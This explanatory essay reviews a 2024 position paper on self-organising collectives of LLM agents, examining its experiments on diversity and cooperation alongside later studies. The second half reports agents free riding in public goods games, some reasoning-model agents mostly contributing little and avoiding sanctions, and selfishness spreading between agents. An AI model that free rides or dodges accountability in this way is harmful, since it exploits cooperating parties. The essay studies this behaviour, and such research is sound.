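# The 2024 position paper on evolving AI collectives by Lai, Potter and colleagues

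## What does the paper propose?

*Position: Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* is a paper about groups of AI agents that talk to one another without a human planning the conversation. Shiyang Lai, Yujin Potter, Junsol Kim, Richard Zhuang, Dawn Song and James Evans presented it on 24 July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. They expect such groups to form online whether or not anyone intends them to, and they ask other researchers to study these groups. They predict that the groups will develop a diversity that people can use and norms that limit the spread of bad behaviour. The paper includes small simulations, most of them with ten copies of one language model.

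The authors come from two fields. Lai, Kim and Evans worked in sociology and at the Knowledge Lab at the University of Chicago, where social scientists work with data scientists and AI researchers, according to the lab's *Team* page. Evans directs the lab, and Kim was one of his doctoral students. The other three worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Potter was a postdoctoral researcher there, and the research institute ACTION lists game theory and the safety of multi-agent systems among her interests. Song is a professor of computer science. Schmidt Sciences, which funds her later work on multi-agent safety, describes her as a leading scholar of computer security. Zhuang was an undergraduate in applied mathematics and computer science. The paper reflects both backgrounds, since its hypotheses come largely from the sociology of networks and its test of norms adds a hostile player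 to a game from economics.

### What the position track asked for

ICML mostly publishes technical results, but in 2024 it opened a separate track for position papers. The programme chairs, Kolter, Heller and colleagues, wrote in their announcement *ICML 2024* that they did this because many of the field's most important discussions were taking place outside technical papers. The track had 75 papers, compared with more than 2,600 in the main track (ICML, 2024).

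ICML's main track required original research with novel results, and reviewers were to judge how far the authors had objectively established them. For the position track, Wagstaff (2023), in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, listed six criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, good writing and a fair account of the literature. Support meant clear reasoning, with evidence "where appropriate". Reviewers did not have to agree with the position. Authors with new research but no position to argue were to submit it to the main track.

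Lai and colleagues call their experiments "exploratory", and publication at this venue gives the results about that much weight. Acceptance means that reviewers found the argument worth the community's time, not that they considered the experimental results established. Since position papers are expected to support their arguments, readers can still ask whether the simulations justify the claims made about them.

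### Agents, context and embeddings

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next. An LLM agent is a large language model set up to do this over many steps. Because the model only produces text, ordinary computer code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, has to run the loop. The harness assembles the model's input, reads the output, carries out the actions specified there and calls the model again. In the 2024 simulations, the harness was simple. A "Mediator" collected invitations, delivered messages and announced the next round, and the agents could act only through words.

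The proposal depends on the fact that conversation changes how a model behaves without changing the model itself. Training fixes the model's weights *θ*, the many numbers that determine how it turns text into predictions. After training, the model takes in some text, its context *c*, and computes a probability *p*(*w* | *c*, *θ*) for each possible next word or piece of a word *w*. The harness draws one, appends it to the context and repeats. Talking to an agent doesn't change *θ*, but every message the agent sends or receives goes into *c*, so two copies with the same weights and different past conversations will answer the same question differently.

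Lai and colleagues call this cross-programming. Agents change one another's behaviour through conversation, roughly as a user steers a chatbot with instructions. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context, which is limited in size. When the researchers later repeated the simulation with a more verbose model, Claude 3, the conversations filled the context after ten rounds. To reach thirty rounds, the researchers deleted the oldest conversations. Anything an agent had picked up in a deleted conversation could survive only if later messages repeated it.

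Lai and colleagues use embeddings to measure semantic diversity, which is how widely a set of texts is spread in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. "The ship sank at dawn" and "the vessel went down at daybreak" share few words, but their embeddings are close together. A common measure of distance between two embeddings *u* and *v* is 1 − (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The diversity of a set can then be calculated as, for instance, the average distance over all pairs. Distance doesn't measure quality, since a sensible sentence and gibberish can be far apart, and in their writing task Lai and colleagues scored the quality of the answers separately.

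### Agents without roles or personas

Lai and colleagues use the term "free-formed AI collective" for a group of agents that interact without assigned roles, relationships or goals and choose their own partners and topics. They contrast such groups with the collectives in earlier research, whose structure people had defined by hand. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) divide the later literature in much the same way, between engineered workflows with mostly central coordination and open-ended societies in which coordination arises from local interaction. One such workflow is AgentVerse, a 2023 system that recruits "experts" for a problem, has them decide on a plan, carries it out, evaluates the result and starts again if the result is poor.

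The best-known open-ended society is the Generative Agents simulation, also from 2023, in which 25 agents lived in a small virtual town and took up daily routines and gossip. Its designers wrote a short biography for each agent, whereas Lai and colleagues gave their agents no profession, temperament, opinions or task. All ten were copies of Anthropic's Claude 2.1. In the opening prompt, the researchers told each agent its name and that it belonged to a group of ten LLM agents named L1, L2, L3 and so on. They also explained that for thirty rounds it could invite another agent to a one-on-one conversation "about any topic" and accept as many invitations as it liked.

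At the start, L1 and L7 differed only in name. The first real differences arose by chance, because the authors set the model to draw each word at random from the most likely candidates, those that together made up 70 per cent of the probability. Two copies given the same prompt would therefore soon write different things. After that, whether the differences grew depended only on which copies talked to each other and what they said.

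This design is unusually bare, but people still influenced the agents. The authors decided that every conversation would have two participants and that there would be thirty rounds, and they called the exercise a "game" in the prompt. The models' training is a second influence, and it is harder to remove. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that all such models have learned from text written by people, which makes it difficult to tell behaviour that arises between agents from behaviour the model has retrieved from its training. They were discussing a Minecraft simulation whose agents became farmers, miners and guards, roles that people have often written about. The same concern applies equally to agents that make friends and praise cooperation.

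### The four claims

Lai and colleagues make four claims for free-formed collectives. The most practical is that these collectives reduce the need for deliberate design. Someone who builds a multi-agent system by hand must decide which roles a task requires and who talks to whom, whereas a free-formed collective might find a workable arrangement by itself. Lai and colleagues describe orienting agents toward advantageous forms of interaction as the primary challenge. They hope that AI researchers and social scientists together can find environments in which good structures evolve "autonomously or with minimal guidance". Some design work would remain, but it would shift from the agents' roles to the conditions under which they meet.

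Lai, Potter and colleagues next claim that conversation produces AI subjectivities, meaning an agent's own perspectives, opinions and values. Their argument requires only that an agent's conversations give it a recognisable and reasonably stable outlook that other copies of the same model lack, whether or not the agent is conscious.

The authors argue that if agents do come to differ in this way, people can benefit, because the collective may produce ideas beyond the range that humans already supply. They illustrate this with a task in which agents write sentences from a fixed set of words. They also claim that agents that have come to trust one another cooperate, that their cooperation confirms the trust, and that the resulting norm restrains members without outside enforcement. This is what "self-regulation" means in the title, and the authors test it with a public goods game, in which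 players pay into a shared pot and one of them contributes nothing.

Much of the reasoning comes from research on people. Human networks often consist of local clusters, in which everybody knows everybody, joined by a few links between distant groups. Hemmatian and colleagues explain that this arrangement, known as a small-world network, can work well because the clusters give separate ideas room to develop and the long links let a good idea reach everyone in a few steps. Lai and colleagues cite Uzzi and Spiro's 2005 study of the networks behind Broadway musicals, and a 2019 study, co-authored by Evans, in which politically mixed teams of Wikipedia editors wrote better articles than one-sided teams. They infer that a decentralised AI collective could benefit in the same way, and that one with a strong hierarchy might not.

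The analogy with human groups is incomplete because ten copies of Claude 2.1 start with no differences between them. Research on human networks mostly explains how a group can preserve and combine differences its members already have, such as the political views of Wikipedia's editors. The copies would first have to develop differences through conversation, which often makes people more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could see one another's estimates moved closer together and grew more confident while becoming less accurate. Separate clusters might still drift apart, as dialects do, but that is a further hypothesis, which the Broadway and Wikipedia studies do not test.

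The argument about norms also starts from clusters. People who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to trust each other and something to lose by betraying that trust, so close-knit groups sustain cooperation more easily than strangers. But Hemmatian and colleagues point out that clustering also suppresses the exploration that difficult problems require. They report a 2025 study in which LLM agents chose their own ties. Agents with similar values formed insular groups and did worse on complex tasks, while agents with varied values built bridges between groups and did better, though extreme variety made the collective unstable. The two benefits that Lai and colleagues promise are therefore in tension, because a collective close-knit enough to enforce its norms may produce few new ideas. Lai and colleagues need a structure that allows both.

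### Three meanings of "diversity"

The title promises that AI collectives will enhance "human diversity", and the phrase can cover three things that call for different evidence.

Diversity can refer to differences between agents, such as L1 holding views that L7 does not. Showing this would require asking both agents the same questions over time and checking that each answers consistently and differently from the other. It can also refer to the spread of the sentences or solutions that a group produces, which is what semantic diversity measures. Or it can mean that the collective comes up with ideas people would not have thought of, which can only be shown by comparing its ideas with what people produce.

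None of these guarantees the others. A single agent can write five very different sentences if the sampling is random enough. Ten agents with distinct outlooks can still produce only ideas found in any library. The largest claim, in the abstract, is that collectives can "spontaneously expand the bounds of human diversity", but the sentence-writing task compares AI agents working alone with AI agents that have talked to one another. A gain on that task would show that the outputs were more diverse. Showing an expansion of human diversity would also require a human comparison group or an argument about how people would use the outputs.

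### The February and June versions

The authors posted a first version, *Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, in February 2024 and a revised one in June. The revision changed "to Enhance" to "Enhance" in the title, which turned a stated purpose into an assertion. The proceedings version, *Position*, also has the assertive title. One should probably not read too much into the change, since the line at the top of the June pages keeps the old wording.

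The change in the abstract is more informative. The February version described opportunities for AI "self-moderation", which became "cross-moderation" in June. The new word fits the mechanism better, because the proposal is for agents to check one another rather than themselves. The title kept "Self-Regulation", where "self" refers to the collective.

The June version also adds an appendix in which the authors repeat the simulations with Claude 3. They explain that Claude 2.1 was among the most capable models with a long context window when they wrote the paper, but that newer models had since overtaken it. The Claude 3 agents sought out more partners, and almost every one talked to every other at least once. Apart from one close pair, the collective therefore had little of the clustered structure that the argument from human networks relies on.

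## Do identical agents become more diverse by talking to one another?

### The cocktail party

Lai and colleagues call their thirty rounds of invitations and one-on-one chats a "cocktail party". Each chat lasted until one of the two agents left. In a conversation included in the appendix, L3 and L5 disagree about nothing. They greet each other warmly, praise each other's eloquence, agree that AI should leave room for life's mysteries and part with a bow.

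The researchers first measured how widely the agents chose their partners. For each agent, they divided the number of different partners it had talked to by the number of conversations it had held, using a ten-round window that moved forward one round at a time. This ratio fell by 0.006 per round, and the equivalent ratio for invitations fell by 0.010. A ten-round window has 21 positions in a thirty-round run, so the invitation ratio fell by about 0.2 in total, or two fewer different agents for every ten invitations. The invitation ratio is better evidence that agents were returning to familiar partners, because the conversation ratio could also fall if agents accepted more invitations and began repeating partners, having only nine to choose from.

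To test whether the topics changed too, the researchers embedded each pair's conversations within a window and measured their distance from the average of all conversations in that window. Tight pairs, which talked more than five times during the party, moved away from the average by 0.002 per round, while loose pairs moved toward it by 0.001. Lai and colleagues conclude that close contact gave pairs their own interests and that conversation made identical agents different. When they ran the party with Google's Gemini Pro, some agents also mixed Chinese into their English sentences. The researchers compare this to a creole, though they concede that multilingual training may explain it.

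The simulation tracked what pairs of agents talked about, not how each agent would answer the same question. This doesn't establish that the agents themselves became more diverse, because L1 could discuss art with one partner and ethics with another while agreeing with both.

With Claude 3, the agents again narrowed their choice of partners, although the network was more evenly connected. Tight pairs moved away from the average at the same rate as before, but loose pairs also moved away, by 0.001 per round. Lai and colleagues call this consistent with the first result because the tight pairs moved twice as fast. But it weakens their explanation, because if occasional partners also drift, some of the drift must come from something other than close acquaintance.

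### Would it happen again?

The p-values for these trends range from below 0.001 to 0.017, but they probably overstate the evidence. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten rounds, and the ten agents were all reacting to one another, so the points on the graphs are far from independent. The researchers also report only one party per model, and a second might have produced a different network.

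Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, criticise the field for relying on single runs. They put fifty agents in a world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, gave them no goal, and ran the same world ten times. In every run, agents first contacted many others, then settled into a few lasting partnerships, defined as contact in at least seven consecutive hourly windows. This supports the 2024 finding that agents left to themselves come to interact with fewer others.

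Some of the same pairs formed in different runs. Pairs that recurred in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as in a null model that kept each agent's number of lasting partners fixed. This excess appeared only with the main combination of model and personas. It was absent in ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, and in five runs with each of three other sets of personas.

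Alisch and colleagues started with fifty different personas, whereas the party's ten copies differed only in name. The recurring pairs could reflect differences the designers built in. Among copies, the narrowing would probably recur, but which agents became friends would be largely a matter of chance. The amount of narrowing also depends on the model. In a single run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents kept up lasting contact with an average of 39 of their 49 possible partners, making them even more sociable than the agents at the Claude 3 party.

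### Sentences from seven words

Lai and colleagues next tested whether the party had made the agents more inventive. They gave the agents a list of seven words, for example "moonlight", "murmured", "timeless", "ocean", "enigma", "concealed" and "journey", and asked for five varied sentences that each used all seven in under 40 words. The five lists they wrote are nearly the same, since each contains a light or time of day, a sound, a word for old, a landscape, a puzzle, a word for hidden and a path. The task therefore covers a narrow range of creative writing.

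A single agent answered the questions repeatedly, to give as many answers as the group. In the "free pairs" condition, agents from the party chose partners, brainstormed with them and then wrote their own answers. In the "bridged pairs" condition, the researchers made agents work with the partners they had talked to least. They measured diversity as the variance of the valid sentences' embeddings, meaning how widely the embeddings spread around their average. A valid sentence had to be coherent, contain all seven words, keep to the length limit and not duplicate another. The results with Claude 2.1 were as follows:

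| Condition | Variance of embeddings | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.078 | 82.3% |
| Free pairs | 0.091 | 94.7% |
| Bridged pairs | 0.110 | 93.2% |

Free pairs were more diverse than a single agent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.254). A difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if free pairs were no more diverse. Lai and colleagues nevertheless describe it as reinforcing their claim. The gain for bridged pairs was significant (p = 0.001), but it was measured against the single agent, not against the free pairs. The bridged pairs also shared members, with L1 in four of the eight pairs and L5 in three, so these two agents brainstormed more than the others and could carry ideas from one partner to the next.

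The improvement in valid answers is clearer, with p below 0.001 for both kinds of pair. But having a partner is an advantage even without the party, because one agent can check the other's first draft. Lai and colleagues give cross-checking part of the credit. They needed a comparison group of paired fresh agents with no shared history to isolate the party's effect, but didn't have one. A single agent told to revise its own draft would also have been a useful comparison.

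Part of the pattern reversed with Claude 3. Free pairs produced significantly more diverse and more valid sentences than the single agent, while bridging added no further diversity. The researchers suggest that the collective had no truly distant agents left to bridge, since almost all of them had already talked. That may be right, but working with a partner improved the answers with both models, and fresh pairs might have done as well.

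### Longer conversations

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a later study that also involved Evans, tested much longer exchanges and had less encouraging results. The researchers put three copies of a model together without a topic, task or roles. By default, every message went to both of the other agents, and each agent could draw on a memory of earlier rounds. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds, and five more were tested for shorter periods.

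The researchers embedded the text from each block of ten rounds and calculated the distance between block *t* and the first block as 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*₁). The distance grew at first and then levelled off. It averaged only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, although the agents kept using new words. Kong and colleagues call this combination of a growing vocabulary and a narrow range of meaning "semantic collapse".

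"Collapse" is a strong word for this result. A levelling-off shows that the conversations stopped moving away from where they began, not that their range of meanings shrank. The normalised Vendi score is a better measure of shrinkage because it estimates how many effectively different meanings a sample contains relative to its size. It fell from 0.716 in the first third of the runs to 0.696 in the last. This decline is real but small, and the stronger finding is that the conversations never ranged far.

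The researchers tried thirteen kinds of intervention. They told the agents to avoid earlier topics, gave them detailed personas, mixed different models, removed the memory, injected random disturbances and trained a model to produce diverse output. None reliably restored coherent diversity. Making word choice extremely random increased one model's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its distance from the starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02 as the text became incoherent. The diversity training made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. Most conditions had just three runs per model, so the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

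Kong and colleagues took six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, gave each to groups of three agents, and compared equal lengths of human and AI discussion. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for the agents, and people ranged more widely on all six questions. A Reddit thread has many more than three contributors, and some of them may answer the question without reading the other replies. When the researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, the gap fell only from 0.140 to 0.126.

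These results are compatible with the drift at the cocktail party, because the two studies measured different things. Lai and colleagues measured each pair's distance from the party's average, while Kong and colleagues measured how far a whole conversation had moved from its beginning. Suppose several pairs start by discussing AI ethics, then one turns to compassion, another to creativity and a third to risk. Each has moved away from the average, but an outsider would still say they were all discussing AI ethics. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found that conversations settled into distinct and fairly stable clusters, but the average distance between the clusters' centres was only 0.162. In one model, Phi-4, the first cluster was about clarifying tasks and the second about feedback and learning.

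However, the later study does not directly test the 2024 proposal. At the party, ten agents chose their partners and talked in private, so each built up a different history. Kong's three agents mostly read the same messages, so they had little chance to form the separate clusters that Lai and colleagues rely on. Kong and colleagues also tried groups of ten, but for only thirty rounds and still with shared messages.

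Another of their results suggests that private conversations might not help much. A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in the same way. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a model's tendency to repeat whatever is already common in its context, which makes it more common still. If so, two agents in a private chat would have the same problem.

### Similar and dissimilar partners

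Copies of one model may also be a poor starting point for new ideas. Potter, another of the 2024 authors, led a study of what happens when models with different internal workings meet. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested all 276 pairs that can be made from 23 models, including each model paired with itself. They ran the same texts through both models in a pair and compared the patterns of internal activity. The resulting similarity score can range from 0 to 1. They then estimated

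*Y*ᵢⱼ = *α* + *β* · similarityᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *Y* is the outcome for models *i* and *j*, *u* and *v* absorb each model's general tendencies, and *ε* is the remaining error. The coefficient *β* shows whether a model does better or worse with a similar partner than its usual performance would predict.

Pairs of similar models cooperated better in all four games that tested this. In one, a model had to guess its partner's secret word from a one-word hint, and the most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66 per cent more often than the least similar. In four creative tasks, similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers. The effect was largest for haiku (*β* = −3.4), where moving from no similarity to complete similarity would mean about three or four fewer distinct poems out of ten. Quality showed no clear trend.

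A collective of copies is at the similar end of this scale, where cooperation is easiest and novelty lowest. This is consistent with a group that gets along well and keeps returning to the same themes. But Potter and colleagues calculated similarity from the models alone, before any interaction, and their pairs had no long history together. The study therefore cannot show whether thirty rounds of conversation would make two copies behave like dissimilar partners. It suggests that a designer who wants new ideas should start with different models. Potter and colleagues list the 2024 paper's design among those that use a single model without exploring combinations.

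Even mixing different models may not be enough. When Kong and colleagues put three different models together for 200 rounds, they found no reliable gain in diversity. Potter's pairs brainstormed once and then wrote, so mixing models may widen the first round of ideas without keeping a long conversation from narrowing. Designers may also be able to increase diversity by giving agents different values. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues found that communities with varied values from the start wrote more creative principles for themselves, although extreme variety made the communities unstable.

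### Comparisons with people

The evidence so far concerns how varied the agents' output is. Testing the paper's largest claim, that AI can add to human diversity, requires a comparison with what people produce. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class or living in a messy room. About half were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 other native languages. The researchers then gave three AI models personas based on the participants' age, education, language and other details, and set them the same task.

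Every simulated pool of metaphors was less diverse than every human pool. The best simulation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people writing without AI. It improved when personas with other native languages wrote in those languages first, but still fell short of the least diverse human group. Only GPT-4o mini at its most random setting exceeded the plateau that the other simulations reached, and about one word in seven was then gibberish. The personas wrote alone, so the experiment did not test whether talking to one another would have made their metaphors more diverse. It does show how much more diverse a collective's output would have to be before it expanded the range of human ideas, at least for short metaphors.

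An AI collective could add to human diversity without being very diverse itself, provided its ideas were unlike people's. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula that makes this precise. If a share *x* of the population uses AI, the diversity of everything the population writes is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*ₕ + *x*²*D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*ₕₐ.

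Here *D*ₕ is the average difference between two texts written without AI, *D*ₐ the average difference between two texts written with it, and *D*ₕₐ the average difference between one of each. When few people use AI, adding more users raises diversity if *D*ₕₐ > *D*ₕ, meaning that AI-assisted texts differ more from human texts than human texts differ from each other. As *x* grows, *D*ₐ matters more, and a narrow source of ideas starts to reduce overall diversity.

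To apply the formula, Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and answers to questions such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. In the examples they print, people suggest an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud and energy-stealing aliens, while all three AI answers involve dark matter. Diversity generally fell as the share of AI users rose, most steeply when users copied the output of a single model, even though average quality improved. Using several models and personas reduced the loss in most settings, and in some of them diversity peaked when only part of the population used AI. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing the collected texts, so they did not observe how people's habits change as AI spreads.

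Diversity also depends on how people use the AI's ideas. When AI offered ideas and people wrote the final text, Nguyen and colleagues found that answers to the hypothesis questions were slightly more diverse than those of people working alone, while stories were slightly less diverse. Dong and Yakura found a clear loss of diversity when AI supplied ideas, but their writers received complete metaphors that they could submit almost unchanged. When people wrote their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them, the metaphors were about as diverse as those written without AI, although the explanations became more alike.

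## Can a collective resist or regulate a harmful agent?

Lai and colleagues tested their claim about self-regulation by having agents from the cocktail party play a public goods game, first with one another and then with a free rider, a player that never contributes.

### The public goods game

In this version of the game, each of two players starts with $100 and decides how much to put into the shared pot. The pot grows by 30 per cent and the players split it equally, however much each of them put in. A player who contributes *c* while its partner contributes *d* ends with

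100 − *c* + 1.3(*c* + *d*)/2 = 100 − 0.35*c* + 0.65*d*.

Each dollar contributed therefore costs the giver 35 cents and brings the partner 65 cents. If both players give everything, each ends with $130. If neither gives anything, each keeps $100. If only one gives everything, it ends with $65 and its partner with $165. The pair earns the most in total when both give everything, but each player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever its partner does.

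The prompt included these rules and the fact that the game would end after the payout, but it gave the agents no goal. An agent playing only for its own money would have contributed nothing.

### Contributions after the cocktail party

Two copies of Claude 2.1 with no earlier conversations contributed $72.50 on average. L1 and L10, who had often talked at the party, contributed $87.80, and L1 and L6, who had never talked to each other, contributed $97. Both averages were significantly higher than $72.50. The pattern was similar with Claude 3, which contributed $69.25 outside the collective and $86.88 inside it.

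With both models, agents from the party gave more. But each model had only one party, and L1 played in both of the Claude 2.1 pairs. Repeating a game with the same two agents shows how much their choices vary by chance, but not whether agents from a different party would be as generous.

### How selfishness spreads

A player that has just met a free rider may hold back in its next game to avoid another loss. Its next partner, who did nothing wrong, may then hold back too. Lai and colleagues call this "infection" and measured it by running a chain of three games 20 times.

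In one chain, L1 played a free rider, then L1 played L10, and then L10 played L9. First-order infection is the change in L1's contribution after it met the free rider. Second-order infection is the change in L10's contribution after it played L1. L10 never met the free rider itself. Another chain used L1, L6 and L8, and a comparison chain used agents with no earlier conversations. The average contributions were as follows:

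| Model and setting | First-order player, before and after | Fall | Second-order player, before and after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, outside the collective | $72.50, $34.00 | $38.50 | $80.00, $27.00 | $53.00 |
| Claude 2.1, chain with L10 | $100.00, $79.75 | $20.25 | not given | no effect |
| Claude 2.1, chain with L6 | $100.00, $86.75 | $13.25 | not given | no effect |
| Claude 3, outside the collective | $65.75, $39.75 | $26.00 | $82.85, $55.50 | $27.35 |
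| Claude 3, inside the collective | $66.25, $41.00 | $25.25 | $75.00, $64.50 | $10.50 |

With Claude 2.1, meeting the free rider affected the party agents less. Agents without a history cut their contributions by more than half, while L1 cut its contribution by 20 per cent in one chain and 13 per cent in the other. Both differences were significant.

The lack of any second-order effect adds little separate evidence, because it largely follows from L1's behaviour. L10 and L6 had played a partner who still gave about $80 or $87, whereas their counterpart outside the collective had played one who gave $34. L10 and L6 therefore had much less reason to hold back.

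The large second-order fall in contributions outside the collective is also hard to explain as fear of losing money. On these averages, the player who met the free rider lost about $25 in that game. The next player lost only about $6 but cut its contribution by more. One agent in this setting justified a smaller contribution by "the risk of unequal contributions", so unfairness may have mattered as much as the loss.

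GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro agents also became less generous at both steps, but the researchers tested those models only outside a collective, so the evidence that a collective offers protection comes from Claude alone.

### The Claude 3 replication

Lai and colleagues describe the Claude 3 results as similar to those from Claude 2.1 and conclude that the free rider had less influence inside the collective. For first-order infection, the difference was only 75 cents, with contributions falling by $26.00 outside the collective and $25.25 inside it. The Claude 3 agent therefore had almost none of the protection that L1 had in the Claude 2.1 games.

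The second-order drops differ more, at $27.35 and $10.50. This comparison is also fairer than the one with Claude 2.1, because both second-order players had faced partners who gave about $40. The effect may be real, but the researchers report no significance tests for infection with Claude 3, and the inside figure comes from a single agent.

The starting contributions are also puzzling. The party agent that met the free rider began at $66.25, about the same as the agent without a history and well below the $86.88 that members gave each other. Perhaps it gave less because the free rider was a newcomer. If so, it was following a norm of generosity to fellow members rather than a general norm of cooperation.

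### Trust, norms or leftover text?

Personal trust doesn't explain the party agents' generosity well, since L1 and L6 had never talked and still gave $9.25 more than L1 and L10. Lai and colleagues suggest that differences in the agents' personalities may be responsible. A norm shared by the whole group would be a better explanation, because people who share a norm can cooperate with strangers.

A simpler possibility is that the agents continued in the spirit of the party's conversations, as language models tend to do with text in their context. Those conversations were still in their context when the game began, and the published example is full of talk about compassion, dignity and shared values. The prompt also asked for a reason before the contribution, so an agent could write something high-minded and then choose an amount to match. One agent recalled L1's commitment to the greater good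 in their "rich dialogues" and gave $100. A single agent that had only read such a conversation might have done the same.

The experiment lacked two control groups that would have helped to separate these explanations. In one, agents would hold equally long conversations about something neutral, such as cooking. If they gave just as much, contact itself would seem to explain the giving. In the other, agents would read the party's conversations without taking part. If they also gave just as much, reading the text would be enough.

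An effect of leftover text might still reflect a norm, since the context is the only place where these agents could keep one. But whether friendly text alone is enough matters in practice. If it is, a designer can put that text in the prompt and skip the party, and a hostile agent might undo the effect with text of its own.

### Testing for a norm

High contributions alone don't show that a group has a norm, because agents may be imitating one another or hoping for better treatment. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, therefore asked agents about their expectations. They use a standard definition, under which a norm exists when members act in a certain way, expect others to do so and believe that one ought to. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent privately stated how much members typically contributed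 and how much it considered acceptable.

The answers became more alike over time. Agents that had given less than they considered acceptable tended to give more in the next round, although GPT-4o-mini agents did not. This is better evidence of a norm than the 2024 game provides, but the method helped produce these results. The researchers showed the agents their own earlier answers, and adding the questions raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 out of 10, depending on the model. The prompt also told agents they might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group".

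Muralidharan and colleagues then replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers who considered half the usual contribution acceptable. The gap between the newcomers and the rest shrank within five rounds. It almost disappeared in groups that had already played for 20 rounds, but some of it remained in groups that had played for ten. These newcomers could adapt, whereas the free rider in the 2024 paper always contributed nothing. A group that can win over agents with lower standards may therefore still be unable to deal with one that never adapts. Muralidharan and colleagues also used small models, so larger ones might respond differently.

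### Cooperation as a default

Claude 2.1 agents with no history gave $72.50 in a game where giving nothing pays best, which means much of the cooperation was there before anyone talked. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models cooperate for a reason or by default. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fall short, they lose all their savings with probability *p*. An equal split of the target is 20 units each.

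When *p* is zero, contributions are wasted because there is nothing to protect, but four of the five models still contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B gave around 20 units, Grok 4.20 gave 37, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Neutral wording made little difference, but when the researchers added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, the Claude and Gemini agents gave almost nothing at zero risk. If one added instruction can stop agents from cooperating, thirty rounds of warm conversation could plausibly make them cooperate more, which supports the context explanation.

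Huynh and colleagues also found that a group can fail even when its members don't copy an uncooperative agent. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in every game, since nearly all of them contributed two units per round regardless of the risk. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. The Gemini agents kept contributing exactly their share, so the group had no surplus to cover the shortfall.

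Free riding can also spread without persuasion if owners replace low-earning agents with copies of high-earning ones. In this game, an agent that contributes less than the others in its group can expect to end up with more, so low contributors may take over. The researchers modelled this process for a population of six and found that it favoured Qwen. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the resulting groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when models were equally likely to be chosen. In larger, randomly mixed populations, the process favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The success of free riders therefore depends partly on the size of the population.

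### Punishment, partner choice and rules

Agents in the 2024 game could not identify a free rider in advance, punish it or refuse to play with it. "Self-regulation" in this game means only that the agents imitated the free rider less. The free rider even gains from their generosity, ending with $165 when its partner gives $100 and about $147 when its partner gives $72.50. Lai and colleagues also suggest that agents with strong norms could alert human overseers to dangerous agents, but they did not test this.

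In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), seven agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B agents almost always chose sanctions and contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens to their group, slightly more than people had in an earlier experiment. Agents running OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. They chose sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, so they usually could not be punished for contributing little.

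Not all reasoning models behaved this way. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose sanctions and never free rode, though it contributed only a little over half its tokens. The temptation to free ride was also greater than in the 2024 game. When all seven players join the same group, a player who gives a token loses about 77 per cent of its value, compared with 35 per cent in the two-player version, the only one Lai and colleagues tested.

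Even the cooperative models made little use of punishment. People in the earlier experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. Most of these groups would do little to deter a persistent free rider.

Choosing partners is a milder sanction. In one version of their game, Muralidharan and colleagues had agents rate one another and used the ratings to form the next groups. Low contributors received worse ratings and had fewer chances to start a group, but this barely changed what they gave. Group discussion affected them much more. The groups excluded fewer than 1 per cent of agents.

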